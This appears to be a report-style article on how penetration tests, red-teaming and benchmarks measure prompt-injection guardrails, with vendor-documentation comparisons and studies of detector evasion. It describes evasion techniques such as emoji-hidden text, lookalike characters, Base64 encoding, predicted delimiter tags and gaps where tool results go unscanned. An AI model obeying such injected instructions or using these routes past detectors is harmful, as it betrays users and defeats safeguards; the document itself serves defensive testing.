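# Penetration tests and red-teaming as measures of how well guardrails stop prompt injection

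## Prompt injection, guardrails and the kinds of test

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or user's. The term dates from 2022. Companies that sell AI models or security products for them offer safeguards against the attack, called guardrails, and publish figures on how well these work. Outside testers publish figures too. Two honestly reported figures for the same system can differ by a factor of twenty or more because testers count different things.

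### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant's software fetches the messages, joins them to the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and passes everything to the model as one text (the prompt). A scammer has hidden an instruction in one of the messages to add a certain link to the summary. If the model follows it, the user sees a malicious link in a summary that looks trustworthy. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) use much the same attack as their worked example in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They point out that the damage depends on where the link leads, since it might steal data or install malware. An assistant that can also send mail is more dangerous, because the scammer can instruct it to forward something without the user having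 to click.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the scammer's email as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text). David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

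The email case is an indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in a document, web page, email or tool result that the model reads. In a direct injection the attacker types to the model, for example telling a car dealer's chatbot to disregard the dealer's instructions and quote an absurd price. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A direct attacker is the system's main user and needs only access to it, while an indirect attacker needs control over something the model will read, and the victim is usually the user.

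People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants dangerous advice that the provider trained the model not to give. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", insists that the two are different. Under his definitions, which the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Not everyone follows this distinction. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack, and according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of threats, from OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection. The same article criticizes product pages that advertise protection from prompt injection without specifying which of these attacks the term covers.

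The difference can be large for a buyer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran three published detectors, programs that label text as an attack or as harmless, on several kinds of attack. They missed 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts, but 69% to 97% of attacks in which an instruction inside a document changed the model's task to something harmless in itself, such as answering in a cipher or in another language.

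### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop such attacks. A detector is a guardrail outside the model that checks text before or after the model handles it. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are language models prompted to look for injections. The response to flagged text is a separate setting. For example, Microsoft lets customers of its detector either block the text or only annotate it.

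Providers also train the model itself to prioritize the developer's and the user's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. Developers can help by marking off the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, a technique called spotlighting.

Detection and training make an attack less likely to work. David C's reservation is that both impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he tells readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He puts more weight on ordinary code outside the model that controls which tools the model may use and on what. If an assistant has no means of sending mail, no malicious email can make it send any. Willison (2026) similarly advises running coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with little supervision, in a sandbox, restricting their network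 access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. Such limits make an assistant less useful, since one that cannot send mail cannot send it for its owner either. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which reviews many kinds of preventive measures, reports that all of them significantly reduce usability.

Developers stack these layers to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which also reports that injection success rates have declined as training methods improved. Stacking makes any test harder to interpret, because a result for the model alone may not hold for a product that combines it with a detector and a set of permissions.

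### How far an attack gets

An attack on a layered system can fail at several points. The detector may catch it. If not, the model may still not follow the injected instructions. If the model does follow them, producing the answer or attempting the action that the attacker wanted, the surrounding software may deny permission. An action that goes through may still do no harm, for example because the address was wrong or the file was empty.

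In a hypothetical test of the email assistant, testers plant 100 emails, each with an instruction to forward a confidential document to an outside address. The detector removes 40 and labels the other 60 harmless. The model follows the instruction in 12 of those 60 and tries to send the document. A rule about outside recipients blocks seven of these attempts. Of the five messages that are sent, two carry the wrong attachment and three deliver the document.

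Several different figures can correctly describe the same 100 emails. An analyst of the detector could report a 60% evasion rate, the share of attack texts that the detector labels harmless, whether or not the attack then works. An advertisement would more likely give the complement, a 40% detection rate. Someone studying the model behind the detector could report that it obeyed 12% of the attacks. The product's owner could report a 3% attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in the whole system. Other denominators give further figures. The model obeyed 20% of the attacks that reached it (12 of 60), and 25% of its attempts to send the document ended in harm (3 of 12).

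Published papers measure attack success inconsistently. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) define "attack success" only as evading the detector, and they warn that evasion does not mean the model carries out the attack. By their definition, the invented assistant has an attack success rate of 60%. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports separate rates for an agent's acceptance of the planted text and for the harmful action that follows, and calculates the second only over cases where the planting succeeded.

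Real figures can fall even more steeply than the invented ones. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it emails. To succeed, an email had to make the assistant send a message with specified contents to a specified address. Entrants made about 371,000 submissions in the first phase. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those went undetected. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 triggered the sending tool, 6,100 of those got the address right, and 3,000 also got the contents right, which is less than 1% of all submissions.

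Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) later analysed the same data in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. They give 50.6% for getting past the defence, 11.1% for calling the tool and 0.8% for full success. The 11.1% is higher than 7,200 out of 371,000 (1.9%) because the contest also recorded what the model did with emails that the detector had flagged, and the 11.1% includes those.

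About 19% of the flagged emails triggered the tool, against 4% of the undetected ones, which Abdelnabi and colleagues read as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. Multiplying rates from separate tests is therefore unreliable. Half the emails evaded detection and 11.1% of all emails triggered the tool, so multiplication predicts that 5.6% did both, about three times the true share. Biswas found no such trade-off. With two small open models behind the detectors, attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as attacks they caught, roughly 40% of the time. Whether evasion weakens an attack seems to depend on the attacks and the detector, so only a test of the assembled system can show whether it does.

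### Judges, false alarms and attack budgets

Each of these counts needs a judge, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the invented case, the attack success rate is 12% if the judge accepts any attempt to send the document, but 3% if it requires delivery. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses a lenient judge, instructed to count any step towards the attacker's goal as success.

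Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, scored 14,560 runs of an agent framework twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model. The two methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). The attacker's goal made a much bigger difference than the choice of judge. The model judge counted 35.7% of runs as full successes when the goal was only to get a certain string into the answer, but 2.5% when the agent had to attempt an action such as sending an email or transferring money, so a single average would not describe either kind of goal. Testers can check an automatic judge against people. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the judgments sampled.

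That benchmark also records whether the agent completed the user's own task, because a detector that flagged every email would have an evasion rate of zero but be useless. The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or tasks that a guardrail blocks, measures this problem. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them picks the threshold above which a text counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless email.

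Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. They flagged between 13% and 46% of these. Such prompts are meant to provoke false alarms, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. But even a 1% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with that rate raises about a hundred false alarms for each attack that arrives.

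The attack budget is the number of attempts, the time or computing power, and the feedback available to the attacker. The email contest gave entrants a generous budget. They knew how the defences worked, learned after each submission which hurdles it had cleared, and faced no penalty for failing. Teams that beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that beat a language model acting as detector made 506, with an enormous spread around both averages. A low success rate per attempt gives little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded, yet in one setting that stacked all the defences, about one in six of the teams that tried got through.

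### Kinds of test

The usual names for tests describe different arrangements between attacker and defender.

| Kind of test | Who attacks | With what knowledge | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Software replaying a fixed list of attacks | None of the particular system, and no feedback | One run, easy to repeat | A rate for each system |
| Penetration test | Hired specialists | Whatever the contract grants, from a customer's view to full documentation | Usually days or weeks | A report of findings, ranked by severity |
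| Red-teaming | The provider's own staff, outside experts or attack software | Anything from public information to full access | Weeks, or repeated rounds | Failures, and sometimes rates |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | Mostly what an outsider can discover | Open-ended | Separate reports, with payment for valid ones |

A static benchmark is the easiest way to compare systems, because each of them faces the same attacks. Its weakness is that real attackers revise. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to how the particular guardrail behaves, and a guardrail can do well on a familiar list and badly against fresh attempts. Meta SecAlign, a model with special training against injection, gave way to under 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest against it, the figure was 32%. (The replay was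 itself a static test, since nobody rewrote the emails for the new target. The list was just harder.)

Penetration testers attack one defined system within an agreed time and scope. A finding proves that a route to harm exists, which is often what the owner most needs to know, but it doesn't show how often the route works. A report with no findings is harder to interpret, because the testers may have run out of time. *AI security testing*, guidance from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends that these tests cover the tools and infrastructure as well as the model. It also recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the access controls, bypassing the model, because an injection can override a restriction that exists only in the model's instructions.

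Red-teaming is the least precisely defined of these terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that organisations use it for anything from security assessments with penetration testing to evaluations of the AI features alone. Their team at Microsoft starts from a possible harm and works backwards to how an attacker might cause it. In one operation, they used injections to discover a product's internal functions, planted an instruction that produced a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A benchmark of isolated prompts would not have contained that sequence. As well as finding failures, the team uses software to repeat attacks at scale, partly to estimate how likely a failure is.

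In a bug bounty, the company pays researchers for the valid flaws they find, not for their time as in a penetration test. A bounty can attract far more people than a contract would, but the company does not know how many tried and gave up, so it cannot work out a success rate from the number of reports. A month with few reports may mean that the product is strong, or that researchers found better-paid work elsewhere.

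## What providers document about their guardrails

A provider's manual is good evidence of how its guardrail is set up, including what is on by default, which text the detector reads and how much of it. The provider decides these things, and a customer can check most of them in an afternoon. The manual is much weaker evidence of how many attacks the detector catches. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud all sell access to models together with a prompt injection detector, and their manuals are detailed enough to base tests on.

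An attack can get past one of these products for three reasons. The detector may have been off, or the text may never have reached it. The text may have exceeded a documented limit that the buyer overlooked. Or the detector may have scanned the text and labelled it harmless, even though the provider lists that class of attack as covered. Customers can turn on a detector by changing the settings, and they can often work around a documented limit with extra code, but they can do little about a detector that misses attacks it is supposed to recognise.

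Providers document different ways of handling encoded text. An attacker can write an instruction in Base64, a standard way of turning data into a string of letters and digits, which many language models can read. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists encoded content among the limitations of its detector, Model Armor, which does not decode it. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that AWS deliberately lets encoded input through and checks the model's answer instead. Microsoft lists encoding attacks among the classes that its detector, Prompt Shields, recognises. If the same encoded instruction got past all three, that would be a documented limit at Google, a design decision at AWS and, assuming the customer had switched on the right shield, a detection failure at Microsoft.

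### Text that never reaches the detector

If the email assistant were built on Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, its developer could attach Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that includes one for prompt attacks. A developer's instruction that the model is a polite banking assistant looks a lot like an attacker's instruction that the model is now a chemistry expert, so the filter has to distinguish the developer's text from the user's. Developers who send text to a model with the InvokeModel call or its streaming version have to wrap the user's input in special tags. Without the tags, the filter doesn't check any of the text for prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

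This is easy to miss because, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, every other filter scans the whole prompt when there are no tags. A developer who forgot the tags and tested the guardrail with a hateful message would see the message blocked, and could reasonably conclude that everything was working.

Tags also let developers exclude text from scanning, which saves time and money. In one of AWS's examples, a prompt contains the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documentation and the user's question, and only the question needs scanning. Skipping the search results is safe as long as attackers can't edit the documentation. AWS also recommends a new random tag name for every request, because an attacker who can predict the tag can close it early and put the rest of their text outside the scanned part.

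Another call, Converse, needs no such tags. However, AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that a guardrail attached to it does not evaluate tool results, tool definitions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. If the assistant fetches mail with a tool, the guardrail does not examine the scammer's email, which arrives as a tool result, or the model's attempt to forward a document, which is in the tool-call arguments. The developer would have to pass the email to the guardrail some other way, for example by copying it into the message text.

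Microsoft divides Prompt Shields into one shield for direct attacks, which the user types, and another for indirect attacks, which come through documents. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry platform, opens by describing prompt shields as on by default, but a table further down lists the shield for indirect attacks as off. A buyer who read only the opening would wrongly think that an email assistant with the default settings was protected against indirect attacks. Microsoft's list of default safety policies also includes an entry for injection by users but none for injection through documents.

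On Microsoft's older platform, developers who turn on the document shield must also mark each document with delimiters before the shield can check it for indirect attacks. The user shield on that platform checks only the latest user message. The newer platform can scan tool results directly, but this feature is in preview and works only for agents built with Microsoft's own agent service, so developers who write their own agent around a Microsoft-hosted model can't use it.

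A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one assigned to the underlying model. For example, if a security team configures the model's guardrail to check documents and a product team later gives its agent a custom guardrail for offensive language, the agent loses the document check. The model's settings page still shows the check as configured.

Microsoft also offers a version of spotlighting that converts documents to Base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. The feature is in preview, is off by default, and does not work for agents. It uses more tokens and can push a large document over the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions Base64 to users, which can confuse them.

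Finally, a detector can be on, receive the text and recognise the attack without stopping it. AWS offers a "detect" setting that takes no action, and Google Cloud has an "inspect only" mode that writes the detection to a log. Google Cloud recommends starting in that mode, which lets a customer count false alarms before turning on blocking, but the customer has to remember to make the change. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict that the calling service has to enforce.

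### Limits that the manuals state

In 2025, the prompt-injection filter in Google Cloud's Model Armor had a limit of 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. The filter was less accurate on longer inputs, but the service returned no error. An attacker could therefore have hidden an instruction at the end of a long email thread, and the application would have received no warning.

Google Cloud raised that limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and to 65,536 in August 2026, according to its *Model Armor release notes*. The new limit is about 262,000 characters, or a short book. The service also no longer skips long texts silently. When a text is over the limit and the filter finds nothing, it now returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match". Applications have to check for this result, because code that blocks only on "match" will still let a skipped text through. The service also skips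 files larger than 4 MB.

Microsoft's limit is much lower. According to *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Prompt Shields accepts up to 10,000 characters for a prompt and another 10,000 in total for up to five documents. Ten thousand characters is under 2,000 words, less than many contracts or web pages. Longer text produces an error, according to the troubleshooting advice in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, so the developer knows when text exceeds the limit. Developers usually split long documents into pieces, but an instruction split between two pieces may look harmless in each.

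Model Armor has a similar weakness because it inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no record of the conversation. It can detect an attack spread over several messages only if at least one of them looks suspicious on its own. It can read text in PDFs and Office files but does not screen images embedded in them, so it does not check for a malicious instruction in a screenshot inside a PDF, even if the customer has turned on both document and image screening.

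Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on eight languages, and Google Cloud tested its filter in nine. Both companies warn that quality may vary in other languages. AWS offers its filters in two tiers. The older Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). Only the Standard tier detects users' attempts to extract the developer's instructions. A customer who set up a guardrail before June 2025 and never changed it may well still have the Classic tier.

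AWS says it lets encoded input through because attackers can nest encodings inside one another, and decoding every variation would be slow and would cause false alarms on product codes and technical documents. It prefers to filter the answer, since a harmful answer is harmful however the attacker encoded the question. The Standard tier also blocks requests for an encoded answer, which attackers could otherwise use to get past the output filter. Customers who want stricter filtering can define encoded text as a forbidden topic.

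This is a reasonable defence against a user who wants dangerous advice. It seems much less suited to indirect injection, where the harm is often an action. A message that forwards a confidential contract contains nothing hateful or violent for an output filter to detect, and with the Converse call, the guardrail does not examine the arguments of the tool call that sends it. An encoded instruction in an email could therefore reach the model and cause it to forward the contract without any filter examining the relevant content.

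### What a promise to detect amounts to

The three companies all say they protect against prompt injection, but they promise different things. AWS defines prompt injection as a user prompt designed to override the developer's instructions, and gives the example of a bank customer who tells the assistant to become a chef. This definition does not cover indirect injection. A developer can put a retrieved email inside the tags so that the filter scans it, but if the filter missed an attack there, that would not contradict anything AWS has written about its coverage.

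Microsoft's documentation is the most specific. It lists four classes of attack in user prompts: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations embedded in a message, role-play and encoding. For attacks in documents, it lists the same four and adds six defined by the attacker's goal, such as gathering information, committing fraud or spreading malware. A tester can write attacks for each class and see which ones get through.

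A single missed attack would prove little, because a detector that caught 95% of encoding attacks could fairly be said to "recognise encoding attacks", and arguably so could one that caught 40%. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts, and it advises customers to add other checks. Without detection rates, a list of attack classes is mainly useful to buyers for deciding what to test.

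These manuals don't give detection rates or false positive rates. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier's protection against prompt attacks as "more robust" than the Classic tier's, but gives no numbers for either. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* reports "higher recall", meaning that the filter catches a larger share of attacks, but doesn't give the share before or after. Neither document describes the attacks used to measure the improvement or reports how the detector performs against adaptive attacks, which later sections cover.

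The settings make comparison harder still. AWS lets customers choose a strength of none, low, medium or high, and Google Cloud lets them choose how confident Model Armor must be before it flags a text. "High" is the strictest setting at AWS but the most lenient at Google, where it limits flags to high-confidence detections, so a test that sets both products to "high" does not compare equivalent settings. Prompt Shields has no such scale and returns only true or false.

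Google Cloud suggests that the strictest detection threshold may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can have serious consequences. But to avoid false alarms, it recommends that customers start at medium, or at the most lenient setting for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. Those customers would learn very little about their own protection from a detection rate measured at the strictest setting.

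### Updates that outdate a test

AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the updates apply automatically. AWS presents the two tiers as a way for customers to control when they adopt new capabilities, but its notice about automatic updates makes no exception for either tier. A test result for Bedrock Guardrails can therefore become outdated even if the customer hasn't changed a setting. An update may well improve the filters, but it could also raise the false positive rate or make them catch fewer attacks of a particular kind, so AWS recommends that customers keep testing.

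Google Cloud gives customers more control. Its *Set the filter version* explains that customers have been able to choose a numbered version of the filters since May 2026. Those who don't choose get the version currently labeled "Stable". When a new version becomes Stable, the old one remains available for 90 days. After that, Google Cloud uses the Stable version for requests that still specify the old one. Each response includes the version that produced it, so customers can easily keep a record of it.

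The detector may change without getting a new version number, however. Google Cloud released version 4 on 18 September 2026, and its version history lists a second set of changes under the same number on 12 November, including better detection of indirect injection. Two tests of "version 4" in October and late November could therefore have measured different detectors. The version has also varied by region. Before version 3 came out, Google Cloud's US multi-region used version 1 and its EU multi-region used version 2, so American and European testers could have got different results from what looked like one product. A tester should record the date and region along with the version.

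Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, is a small classifier that anyone can download and run. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source framework, combines it with a scanner for insecure code and a language model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted the agent from the user's goal. The customer has to install the software and decide what text to pass to it. The detector changes only when the customer replaces it, so test results continue to apply until then. However, attackers can download the same files and practise against them in private for as long as they like.

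### Turning claims into tests

A tester can answer many of these questions with one attack text, provided the detector reliably flags it when it is submitted in the simplest way. The tester then moves the same text to other places, such as a tool result or the end of a long document, and checks the log. If the detector no longer flags it, the new position is the likely cause, since the wording hasn't changed. Measuring the quality of detection requires a larger and more varied set of attacks, along with harmless texts of the same kind to measure false alarms.

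| Documented claim | Test that would check it | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: the prompt-attack filter scans tagged input in InvokeModel calls | Send the reference attack inside the tags, through the finished application | No detection in the log |
| Microsoft: an agent's guardrail can scan tool results | Switch on that scan and have a test tool return the reference attack | No detection at that point |
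| Google Cloud: an over-long text with no match comes back as "skipped" | Put the reference attack after the first 65,536 tokens | The service returns "no match" |
| Microsoft: the document shield recognises encoding attacks | Submit many encoded attacks and many harmless encoded texts | It flags the attacks no more often than the harmless texts |
| AWS: the Standard tier is more robust than the Classic tier | Run the same attacks and harmless inputs through both | Standard misses more attacks and raises at least as many false alarms |
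| Google Cloud: version 4 catches more attacks in conversational text, with fewer false alarms | Run the same conversations through versions 3 and 4 at one threshold | Version 4 catches fewer attacks or raises more false alarms |

The checks with a reference attack are easy enough to repeat after every change to the application, and they are worth doing before any larger test. If the scammer's email never reaches the detector, sending a thousand more attack emails will only measure how well the model resists them without the detector.

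## Outside tests of detectors on their own

The manuals give no detection rates, so buyers have to rely on other people's measurements. The simplest test is to send a detector a list of attack texts, with no product around it, and count how many it labels harmless. Anyone with an account or a downloaded copy can do this, and security firms, consultancies and academics all have. The result is an evasion rate, which does not show whether a model would have obeyed the texts that got through.

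### Disguised versions of known attacks

Researchers from Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that grew out of the university and sells automated red-teaming, worked on one of the broadest of these tests. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) disguised 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreak prompts and sent them to six detectors: Microsoft's Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, two versions of a detector from Protect AI, and one from Vijil.

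Twelve of the disguises change characters by swapping letters for lookalikes, adding accents, inserting spaces or invisible characters, or hiding the whole text in the invisible codes that can follow an emoji. The other eight change words. Software estimates which words most affect the detector's result, then replaces them with synonyms or misspellings.

When the researchers disguised injections with character changes, Microsoft's Prompt Shield labelled an average of 71.98% of them harmless, Meta's Prompt Guard 70.44%, and the second version of Protect AI's detector 20.26%. When they used word changes instead, Prompt Guard labelled only 2.76% harmless. Mindgard concludes in its summary of the study, *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, that there is "no best guardrail".

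The two kinds of disguise seem to test different parts of a detector. A detector's tokenizer cuts a text into tokens before the classifier reads it. Mindgard explains that with the emoji method, the tokenizer discards the hidden text, so the classifier never sees it. Training the classifier better would not help, but a few lines of code that reject the characters used to hide text probably would. Word changes keep the ordinary characters and test what the classifier has learned about attacks. Prompt Guard's two figures suggest that its classifier had learned a fair amount but was easy to confuse with odd characters.

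In July 2024, Aman Priyanshu of Robust Intelligence found that removing punctuation and putting spaces between the letters got malicious prompts past Meta's Prompt Guard 99.8% of the time, according to SC Media. Meta reportedly acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Cisco, which now owns Robust Intelligence, describes the work as a preliminary audit.

The averages also hide a lot. Protect AI's second version has by far the lowest evasion rate of the three above, yet the emoji method got past it every time. If the average gives the twelve methods equal weight, this method alone contributes 8.3 of the 20.26 percentage points, and the other eleven average about 13%. An attacker who can try several disguises will use whichever works, so the average understates the risk from anyone persistent. (Attackers who search systematically do better still, as the next section describes.)

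Hackett and colleagues call their figures attack success rates, but they count a success whenever the detector labels the altered text harmless. Mindgard asserts in its summary that the protected model still interprets such texts correctly, but Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this. The omission matters most for the disguises with the highest scores. Most models can probably read a word with a few stray accents. It is less certain that they can read text hidden behind an emoji, because the model's tokenizer, like the detector's, may discard it. The attack would then get past the detector but have no effect on the model.

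The study did not include harmless texts either, so a detector could have done well by flagging anything unusual. This may partly explain Protect AI's low figure. In a later test described below, the same version flagged 30% of harmless tool results in one simulated environment and 67% in another. The sample size is also in some doubt, because the baseline detection rates for undisguised injections fit a set of 650 prompts better than the stated 476.

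### How the vendors responded

Microsoft had known about the weakness for some time. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a smaller test from 2024, in which Prompt Shield detected 89.03% of undisguised jailbreak prompts. Four of the five methods that altered characters cut that detection rate by 78% to 100%. Changing words cut it by only 5% to 13%. The fifth character method, inserting invisible zero-width characters, raised the rate by 12.32%, to 100%, so odd characters can evidently also make an attack easier to detect.

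Mindgard reported the Prompt Shield problem to Microsoft on 6 June 2024 and published a short notice, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), on 24 June. Microsoft rated the issue moderate in severity. According to Mindgard, Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by October.

Mindgard finished disclosing the larger study's findings to the vendors in April 2025. It says that Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the issues and that all the vendors agreed to publication. The 2025 figures may not reflect how the detectors perform now, because Microsoft can change Prompt Shield at any time and Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2. The figures are therefore more useful for deciding which disguises to test than for choosing a product.

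### New attacks and familiar ones

A detector may also do well on a public list of attacks because its developer trained it on that list or on something similar. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models for this, from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. These models look for harmful content, such as a request for malware. They are not built to notice that an email contains an instruction to forward a file, so their scores don't show how well an injection detector would do. But training on the test material, or on something similar, can raise the scores of both kinds of model.

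Young used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Accuracy counts both the harmful prompts a model catches and the harmless ones it correctly lets through. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a model that lets almost everything through would score lower on the new set even if its detection hadn't changed. Young's separate totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to correct for this. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its detection did get worse. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell by 26 points, but its detection rate changed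 little, from about 22% on the public prompts to between 19% and 27% on the new ones.

Young suggests that models with small gaps may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. But the two with the smallest gaps, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, allowed only about 65% of harmless prompts, and a guardrail that flags many prompts of every kind will also catch a fair number of new attacks.

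Novelty is also hard to separate from difficulty in this comparison. The public prompts mostly ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones put the request in a plausible business or research setting, and some of those would make a human reviewer hesitate. Young acknowledges that the choice of attacks could have introduced bias, gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set, and says the study cannot prove that any model had trained on the public prompts.

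Two of the models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, also failed in a stranger way: they answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases respectively. Both are language models adapted to work as classifiers, and an adversarial prompt could apparently make them respond as ordinary chat models. Detectors of this type can therefore be targets for injection themselves.

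The best evidence on how dedicated injection detectors handle familiar and unfamiliar attacks comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026). Liu tested fifteen publicly downloadable detectors on texts from three sources. Two were AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulated environments in which an agent uses tools to do tasks such as paying bills or changing orders. The third was BIPIA, an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. AgentDojo and τ-bench include a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without a model to get tool results that were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls again. Any result that changed contained an attack.

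For the detection rates, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each set.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Across all fifteen detectors, rank on BIPIA did not predict rank on AgentDojo. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Even between the two agent environments, the correlation was only 0.28.

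A test can mislead buyers when a detector was trained on similar attacks, as PIGuard was. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared open guardrails on BIPIA, and PIGuard came first. Washington University in St. Louis, where a team helped to develop PIGuard, publicised the result in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (Miller). Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. This wasn't cheating, because BIPIA has separate training and test attacks and PIGuard's developers used only the training attacks. But both sets come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document, so the test was much easier for PIGuard than for its rivals.

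In one of Liu's comparisons, training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the attack in an unfamiliar context. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in both agent environments, had trained on injections inside tool results. Liu found none of the test attacks in the five main sources of its training data.

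False alarms were more predictable. A detector that often flagged harmless tool results in one environment usually did so in the other, but its false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of either. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no harmless results in either environment.

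Liu did not test commercial services such as Prompt Shield. The attacks were also static, so a determined attacker would lower all the detection rates but would not change the false alarm rates.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same problem in classifiers built to detect attacks. Fomin combined 18 collections of attacks and harmless texts and trained classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In the usual test, on unseen texts from the same collections, one classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text.) When Fomin instead held out one whole collection at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. On one collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

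The likely reason is that many collections contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier can score very well by learning that texts formatted like office emails are harmless and texts formatted like a known jailbreak collection are not, without learning much about attacks. Fomin showed that this shortcut was available by training another classifier to identify which collection a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, but this commercial interest is little reason to doubt the main result, which makes Fomin's own classifiers look worse than the usual test would.

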